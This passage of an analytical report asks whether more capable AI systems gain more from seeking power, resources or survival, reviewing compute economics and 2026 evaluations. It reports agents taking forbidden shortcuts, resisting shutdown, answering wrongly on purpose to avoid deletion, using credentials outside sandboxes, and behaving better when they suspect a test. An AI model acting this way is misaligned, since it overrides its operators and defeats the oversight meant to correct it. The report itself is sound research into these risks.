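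Rich countries also tend to have higher taxes, which reduce the reward for working. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos) compares the effects of taxes and income in a model matched to international data on taxes, government transfers and hours, and finds that income effects account for most of the difference in hours. This makes satiation more plausible, although satiation is hard to distinguish from leisure becoming more enjoyable. A person with a television, a warm house and money to travel has more ways to enjoy a free evening than a subsistence farmer, and might work less even if extra income were just as valuable to them.

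Within most countries, better-paid workers also work fewer hours than worse-paid ones. But in the richest countries, Bick and colleagues find that hours stay flat or increase as wages rise. This could be because people who enjoy working choose demanding careers and earn more, or because well-paid jobs reward long hours with promotion. People may also care about being richer than their neighbours, which a general rise in incomes can't give them. If any of these explanations is right, predicting an individual's behaviour from the national average would be misleading.

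The pattern in working hours may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on workers wanting time for things other than earning income. A worker with a relative curvature of 1.3 works fewer hours as her pay rises. An AI system with the same curvature but no use for leisure would keep working every available hour, however little it valued the result.

Workers keep their free time as wages rise because extra income loses value faster than their hourly pay grows. For an AI system, a dislike of theft or a wish to follow instructions could play the role that leisure plays for people. But because the pi calculator values every digit equally, a fixed dislike of theft only delays its stealing. Expecting an AI system to follow the same pattern as workers therefore requires evidence both that it values something besides its main goal and that further progress toward that goal loses value quickly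 enough.

### More efficient algorithms and larger computing bills

Computing power is the resource most directly relevant to AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Their central estimate is that the training compute (the number of calculations used in training) needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because it depends on how three families of models respond to extra compute.

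The central estimate implies that a company would need only a sixth as much compute to train a model as good as last year's. But spending on compute has risen quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending by its rival OpenAI is growing about threefold a year.

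Larger training runs for the models on sale may not explain much of this growth. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's statement that most of its recent models used no more than 10^26 operations and that many used considerably less. A commenter there notes that the largest models could still have used more. Companies also need compute to run models for customers and to test research ideas. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

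In economics, a rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads people to use more of a service, which cancels part of the expected saving. Total use of the input can even rise. William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when Britain was burning more and more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

Here, better algorithms lower the price of a given amount of AI work, and customers respond by buying more. Total compute use then depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. When algorithms become *E* times as efficient, we assume the price falls in proportion. If the elasticity is a constant ε, total compute use is multiplied by *E*^(ε − 1). The table shows the effect of a sixfold gain in efficiency.

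| Price elasticity, ε | AI work bought | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 times as much | 0.4 times as much |
| 1 | 6 times as much | the same |
| 1.5 | 15 times as much | 2.4 times as much |

For a buyer who values each dollar equally, elasticity is 1 divided by relative curvature, so the dividing line is the same as in the simplest economic model. A buyer with a curvature of 0.5 has an elasticity of 2 and uses more compute as efficiency improves, while a buyer with a curvature of 2 has an elasticity of 0.5 and uses less.

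The elasticity can't be calculated from the actual figures alone, because they don't separate the effect of efficiency from the other causes of growth in Anthropic's spending. If a sixfold gain in efficiency caused all of the fourfold growth, the elasticity would be about 1.8 and the curvature about 0.56. If algorithms improved as slowly as the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, efficiency gains would have caused none of the growth.

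AI companies can also keep improving their systems without spending more. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) distinguishes physical resources from "logical compute", which also counts gains in efficiency. If efficiency doubles repeatedly, the logical compute available each year grows exponentially even on a constant yearly budget. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate that better algorithms alone would raise the capability score by about 0.3 a year, compared with a recent trend of 0.55. A company could therefore keep its training compute fixed and still progress at roughly half the recent rate.

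### What another doubling of compute is worth

Ho and colleagues' formula also shows why it matters what a company values about a better model:

capability score = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of algorithms

According to this formula, doubling compute adds about 0.12 to the score, however good the algorithms are. If a company valued each point of the score equally, doubling compute would benefit it as much after a year of algorithmic progress as before.

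But Ho and colleagues also find that a model's time horizon grows exponentially with its score. Doubling compute lengthens the horizon by roughly half, from one hour to an hour and a half or from ten hours to fifteen. A year of algorithmic progress at their central rate triples the horizon. If customers pay in proportion to the length of the tasks, that progress also triples the extra revenue from doubling compute. If the company cares only about the score, the same progress leaves the value of doubling compute unchanged.

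The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that discovers such a technique has an extra reason to train at a larger scale. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, had already suggested that efficient models were promising candidates for scaling up.

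Skill and compute also complement each other in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the productivity of researchers, an extra processor contributes 46% more progress, because the researchers have more ideas to test on it. If the price of processors and the value of progress stay the same, the company should double its number of processors.

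This makes it hard to tell which input caused the progress. Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that the company would buy because its research team was more productive. More compute can also lead to better algorithms, since researchers need it to test their ideas. The growth in spending could therefore be partly a cause and partly a result of the gain in efficiency.

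### Rivals, investors and the systems themselves

Competition could produce much the same growth in spending without any rebound effect. If two rivals improve their algorithms equally and this doesn't change the value of extra compute, each still has a reason to match the other's purchases. If both expect the market to become much larger, they also have a reason to spend more, whatever happens to efficiency.

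A company that raises money from investors on the promise of future profits can buy far more compute than its current customers would pay for. If investors became pessimistic, its spending could fall even while its algorithms kept improving. Separating the effect of efficiency from those of funding and competition would require comparing similar companies whose efficiency improved at different rates while the other two stayed the same. Comparing Anthropic and OpenAI can't do this, because their spending grew together in the same market and investment boom.

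Companies make these spending decisions, not their AI models. A company may want more compute to increase revenue, while the model it trains may have no goal that more compute would help achieve. Tadepalli's model of research would still apply to an AI system that developers had put in charge of experiments, since extra processors would become more useful to the work as the system improved. Whether the system wanted them would depend on how much it cared about further progress and what it had to give up to get them.

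An AI system that could rent processors with the money those processors earned would be in the position of Lucas's manager. It would have a reason to rent another processor as long as that processor would earn more than its rent and the system had any use for the profit, even if its main goal were almost fully achieved. Only something other than money, such as the risk of being caught or a reluctance to expand without permission, could outweigh that reason.

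## Tests and incidents involving current AI systems

Researchers can run an AI system on the same task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. No such experiment is possible with a chief executive, to see whether she would still want a larger firm if she were less talented. Most of the experiments on AI systems measure how often models break rules or resist shutdown, not whether greater skill gives a model more to gain by doing so.

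### What a direct test needs

The argument from capability has two steps. First, greater skill makes extra power, resources or survival more useful to an agent. Second, the larger gain makes the agent more likely to pursue them. To test both steps, researchers would have to hold the agent's goal fixed while varying its skill and, separately, how much extra power, resources or survival would help it reach that goal.

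For example, researchers could ask an AI agent to schedule as many deliveries as possible, and give it access to another team's processors but forbid it to use them. They could vary the agent's skill by giving it a crude or a good scheduling program, and vary how much it would gain from breaking the rule by making the processors useful or useless for the job. The table gives invented rates of rule-breaking.

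| | Processors useless | Processors useful |
|---|---|---|
| Crude program | 1% | 6% |
| Good program | 1% | 15% |

Making the processors useful raises the rate of rule-breaking by 5 percentage points for the less skilled agent and 14 for the more skilled one, as expected if the reply is right. If the more skilled agent's rates were instead 10% without useful processors and 15% with them, it would still break the rule more often, but the increase would be 5 points for both agents. Skill would then raise the rate for some reason other than the payoff.

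The researchers would also need to count the extra deliveries the processors allow at each level of skill, since greater skill can raise or lower that number. Even then, a rate shows only how often the net margin is positive. To measure the margin's size, they could make the agent give something up to use the processors, perhaps working time, and increase the amount until it stopped using them.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do all of this, though some vary the payoff and others vary skill.

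Holding a model's goal fixed is difficult because the model may not adopt the goal in its instructions. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), models were assigned the goal of maximising their own payoff, and could give up some of that payoff to benefit the whole group. The experiment varied how much of the benefit went to the model itself. Fable and Opus understood the payoffs perfectly, but still did so in 97.9% and 46.3%, respectively, of the cases where it lowered their own payoff overall. Calculating these models' margins from the assigned goal would therefore give the wrong answer.

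### Making a shortcut more useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to testing half of this report's question directly. The researchers gave ten models seven computer-based tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an AI agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down or ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

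The researchers wrote eight versions of every task and ran each model three times on each version, for 1,680 runs in total. Fixed rules checked what the agent had done to the files and accounts, so the main results don't depend on using another model to assess the agent's behaviour. The agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs, a figure that reflects two manual corrections.

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
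|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| State the rule vaguely | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

When the permitted shortcut was made useless, the models took it in under 1% of runs, down from about 8%. This is good evidence that they had been taking it because it helped with the task.

The zero for critical tasks is only weak evidence that models ignore the size of the gain. When the official procedure was open, they completed 98.9% of tasks, so a shortcut could raise the chance of success by only about one percentage point. Even a much more important task would have given them little reason to use it. Blocking the official procedure made the shortcut worth nearly as much as the task itself. Raising the stakes with the procedure blocked would be a more informative test, but none of the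 eight versions did this.

Agents took the shortcut in only 37 of 210 runs, even with the procedure blocked. In the rest, either something outweighed the value of finishing or the agent couldn't get around the block. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that this version tests both the ability and the willingness to bypass the block.

The ten models differ in skill, but they also come from different companies with different training. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Differences in skill would not easily explain that gap.

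In a small follow-up, the researchers tested the two Gemini models on three of the tasks with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the researchers gave them an approved way to report the problem, which counted as completing the task, shortcuts fell to 4 of 18, as one would expect if a better honest alternative makes rule-breaking less attractive. But a plain reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy also reduced shortcuts to 4 of 18 without that option, so the better alternative may not have caused the drop.

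In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks and looked for attempts to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist termination beyond what the work required. Their corrected estimates of how often this happened ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. In some runs, the instructions warned the model that its operators would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. A more skilled model is more likely to pass, so it has less to gain from resisting termination. Comparing models under this threat would therefore not be a direct test of whether capability changes behavior when the payoff stays the same.

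### Changing what a shutdown would cost

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves an AI agent to make a decision about itself. In one scenario, an agent at a hospital pharmacy has to report faults in its own dose checks, and filing the report will get it switched off. Agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse their shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of those episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

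For 12 of the scenarios, the researchers also wrote versions that weakened one pressure at a time. Three of these changes bear on the survival margin, the amount of its goal that an agent expects to lose by stopping:

| Change | Agents block the needed outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| A restricted mode replaces permanent deletion | 12% |
| Others can reliably do the work without the agent | 16% |
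| A better successor is ready | 19%, not a statistically clear fall |

All three move in the direction the survival margin predicts. In the original scenarios, the work had about a 30% chance of getting done without the agent. Once others could reliably do it, an agent that cared only about the work would have had no reason to resist, but two thirds of the blocking remained.

The agents' stated reasons partly explain this. When others could do the work, agents appealed to the task in about 6% of episodes, down from 12%, and appealed to their own fate as often as before. When a restricted mode replaced deletion, they appealed to their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, and appealed to the task as often as before. Each reason became less common when the circumstance it referred to changed, although stated reasons can be misleading.

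In another comparison, agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. The test was the same in both cases, so the main difference was how much the agents stood to gain by avoiding deletion.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the same model at different levels of skill, and their comparisons between models are hard to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 4% of episodes and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64%. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 one of the highest, at 61%. Resistance seems to fall as capability rises, but in 43% of its cases Haiku handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers count as delay but many people would find reasonable. Some other cases came from mistakes, such as ending the conversation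 too early, so a weak model can seem attached to its own survival because it is bad at following a procedure.

Agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of episodes, a higher rate than for any other kind of decision. Resistance to shutdown requests ranked near the middle. This fits the idea that agents value resources as a means of completing their tasks, although a few kinds of decision appeared in only two scenarios each.

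Models resist shutdown less often when the request interrupts ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests at ten points in recorded programming sessions and other computer tasks. Among seven models, the highest reported rate of resistance was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks, but no model complied in every scenario. Their method could also test whether an agent with a fixed job resists less as it nears the end of that job, as the survival margin predicts.

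Whether an agent resists shutdown can depend more on how clear its instructions are than on anything it stands to lose. Thorstad points out that in an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, one of 13 models tested. Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 67% of runs after the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction, even though the unfinished task was worth the same in both cases.

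### Changing how much a model reasons

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, come closer to varying skill. They asked models whether a company should replace its AI system with another that had better test scores on average. Each model answered twice with the same scores, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the current system when in that role, but recommends switching when in the role of the replacement. A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate near zero.

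Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had self-preservation rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning had the highest, at 77.7%. The rates were only weakly correlated with capability (about −0.2 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions). Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same on those questions, but GPT-5.1's rate was 20.3%.

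Comparing one model at different levels of reasoning effort avoids most differences in training. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had a self-preservation rate of 69.8% at low effort, 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high, so in this case greater skill went with less self-preservation.

But reasoning may be the wrong skill for our question. Extra reasoning helps a model compare the scores and notice that its role shouldn't affect the answer. It doesn't let the model achieve more by surviving, because the scenario gives it no further work to do. Since the replacement is always better on average, an agent that cared only about the company's work would have no reason to stay. The rate falls as the replacement's lead grows, so models do respond to the evidence, but the survival margin doesn't explain their inconsistency.

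A low rate of resisting replacement does not always show good judgement, because a model that habitually gives way will also have a low rate. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including rivals with worse scores, in 51% to 100% of trials.

A better test could combine this method with that of *Instrumental Choices*. Researchers could run one model at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with the official procedure open and then blocked. This would vary the model's skill and the value of the shortcut separately, without changing the model's weights. Researchers would still have to check that the extra reasoning helped with the tasks and didn't mainly help the model find the shortcut.

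### Following a model through training

Training can change a model's skill much more than reasoning effort does, but it may also change the model's goals and habits. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained through rewards (reinforcement learning) are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks involving behaviours such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deceiving people. The tested model describes what it would do, and a second model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour.

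The instructions in some tasks come close to requesting the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend. The model has to explain how it would handle the sceptics, including any steps that people might not immediately notice.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at successive stages of its training. The model is open and has seven billion parameters. The later stages rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. The researchers also tested the start and end of this sequence in a model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often the judge found instrumental behaviour, with 95% intervals in brackets.

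| Stage of training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% (15.8–35.5) | 35.5% (25.0–46.1) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% (34.2–57.9) | not tested |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% (5.3–19.7) | 22.4% (13.2–32.9) |

Reinforcement learning can't explain all of the early rise. The rate had already reached 38.2% after an intermediate stage that trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. It then fluctuated, peaked at step 200 and fell for most of the remaining training.

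The larger model scored higher at both stages where the researchers tested it, but the intervals overlap. Both models answered the same tasks, so we can also compare them task by task. At the end of training, the judge flagged 13 tasks only for the larger model and five only for the smaller one. If size made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 10% of the time.

The fall between the first and last stages is better supported, though the paper reports inconsistent p-values for it. The abstract gives 0.015 and 0.03 for two statistical tests, and the main text gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same tests. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

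The peak is less certain. A second judge agreed with the first on 68.75% of answers on average, but on only 55.26% at step 200, little better than tossing a coin. Agreement reached 88.16% at the end, but even two judges that each flagged 12% of answers at random would agree on 79%.

Alparslan and colleagues also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If the model wrote longer reasoning later in training, the limit could have cut off more of its answers before they described a plan. The paper's tests for the effect of harmful wording in the prompts would not detect this.

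Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence about the instrumental margin, because the test neither rewards the model with resources nor penalises it for describing a clever way to get them. Learning to solve maths problems could also make the model stick more closely to the question, regardless of what it would gain from power.

Experiments with different instructions support this caution. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used the same 76 tasks but added a short passage that either encouraged or forbade instrumental behaviour. For one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of instrumental behaviour was 81.69% with encouragement and 2.82% with the prohibition.

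Model size had a much smaller and less consistent effect. With encouragement, the rate was about ten points higher in the larger of two instruction-trained models, but about eight points lower in the larger of two reasoning models. With the prohibition, the larger model in each pair had the lower rate, by 1.4 and 5.6 points. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. Because one sentence can produce or remove a change in the rate, such changes are a poor measure of how much a model stands to gain.

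### Sandboxes and real websites

Newer models don't always break out of their limits more often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A slight change in what the model could gain from those files would not explain the drop of more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Changes in training, or in how often the models suspected a test, seem more likely causes.

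Some unwanted actions have had effects outside a simulation. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Agents that take a shortcut when the official procedure fails behave similarly, and neither behaviour requires a long-term plan to gain power. But we can't tell from the number of incidents whether the gain from such actions is growing, because the number also rises when people use the models more or give them more access.

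### How behaviour can hide a change in the margin

Training can make a model better behaved while the gain from misbehaving grows. Suppose a model breaks a rule because it would gain 6 units and its aversion to breaking the rule is only 5. Its successor is more skilled and would gain 12, but the developers have also raised its aversion to 20, so the rate of rule-breaking falls to zero even though the gain has doubled.

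Conversely, training that rewards a model for finishing tasks by any means could reduce its aversion to shortcuts while making it so good at the official procedure that it gains less from them. It might then take more shortcuts despite the smaller gain. Training may also change only what a model writes. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that later reinforcement learning might make instrumental plans less likely to appear in OLMo's answers without removing whatever inside the model produces them.

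A model may behave better than usual when its input indicates that it is being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to their prompts, the self-preservation rate of a Qwen3 reasoning model fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, though its rate varied a lot between runs. The rate of a similar model without extended reasoning hardly changed. If more capable models are also better at detecting tests, their measured rates could fall while their behaviour outside tests stayed the same or got worse.

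Awareness of being tested doesn't always have a large effect. The researchers also altered the internal activity of a Llama-based model to strengthen or weaken this awareness. Strengthening it lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, but weakening it left the rate almost unchanged, so awareness was probably not suppressing much self-preservation in the ordinary runs. In the *SurvAIval* scenarios, Kimi K3 wrote in its private reasoning in 95% of episodes that it was probably in a test, and it still resisted in 29%.

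A model can also behave differently because it treats the situation as unreal. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o controlled an agent that was running out of energy and could attack another agent to take the other's energy. The agent attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. An attack gained the same amount of energy in both cases.

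A model's behaviour can also depend on its opportunities, because it can't take a shortcut it doesn't find. If a weak model finds a shortcut in 20% of runs and takes it half the time, it takes shortcuts in 10% of all runs. If a stronger model finds one in 80% of runs but takes it only a quarter of the time, its overall rate is 20%. The stronger model takes shortcuts twice as often, even though it is half as willing to take one it finds. Conversely, developers can prevent many actions by removing a model's internet access, but this doesn't make those actions any less useful to the model.

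Even a direct test could mislead if some models recognise tests more often than others. Suppose making a shortcut useful would raise a weak model's rate of taking it by 10 points outside a test, and a strong model's by 20. The weak model recognises 10% of tests and the strong one 80%, and neither takes the shortcut when it recognises a test. The researchers would then measure an increase of 9 points for the weak model and 4 for the strong one, and conclude that skill had made the payoff matter less. They would be right that the payoff makes each model more likely to take the shortcut, but they could not fairly compare the sizes of the increases unless they made the two models equally likely to recognise the test.
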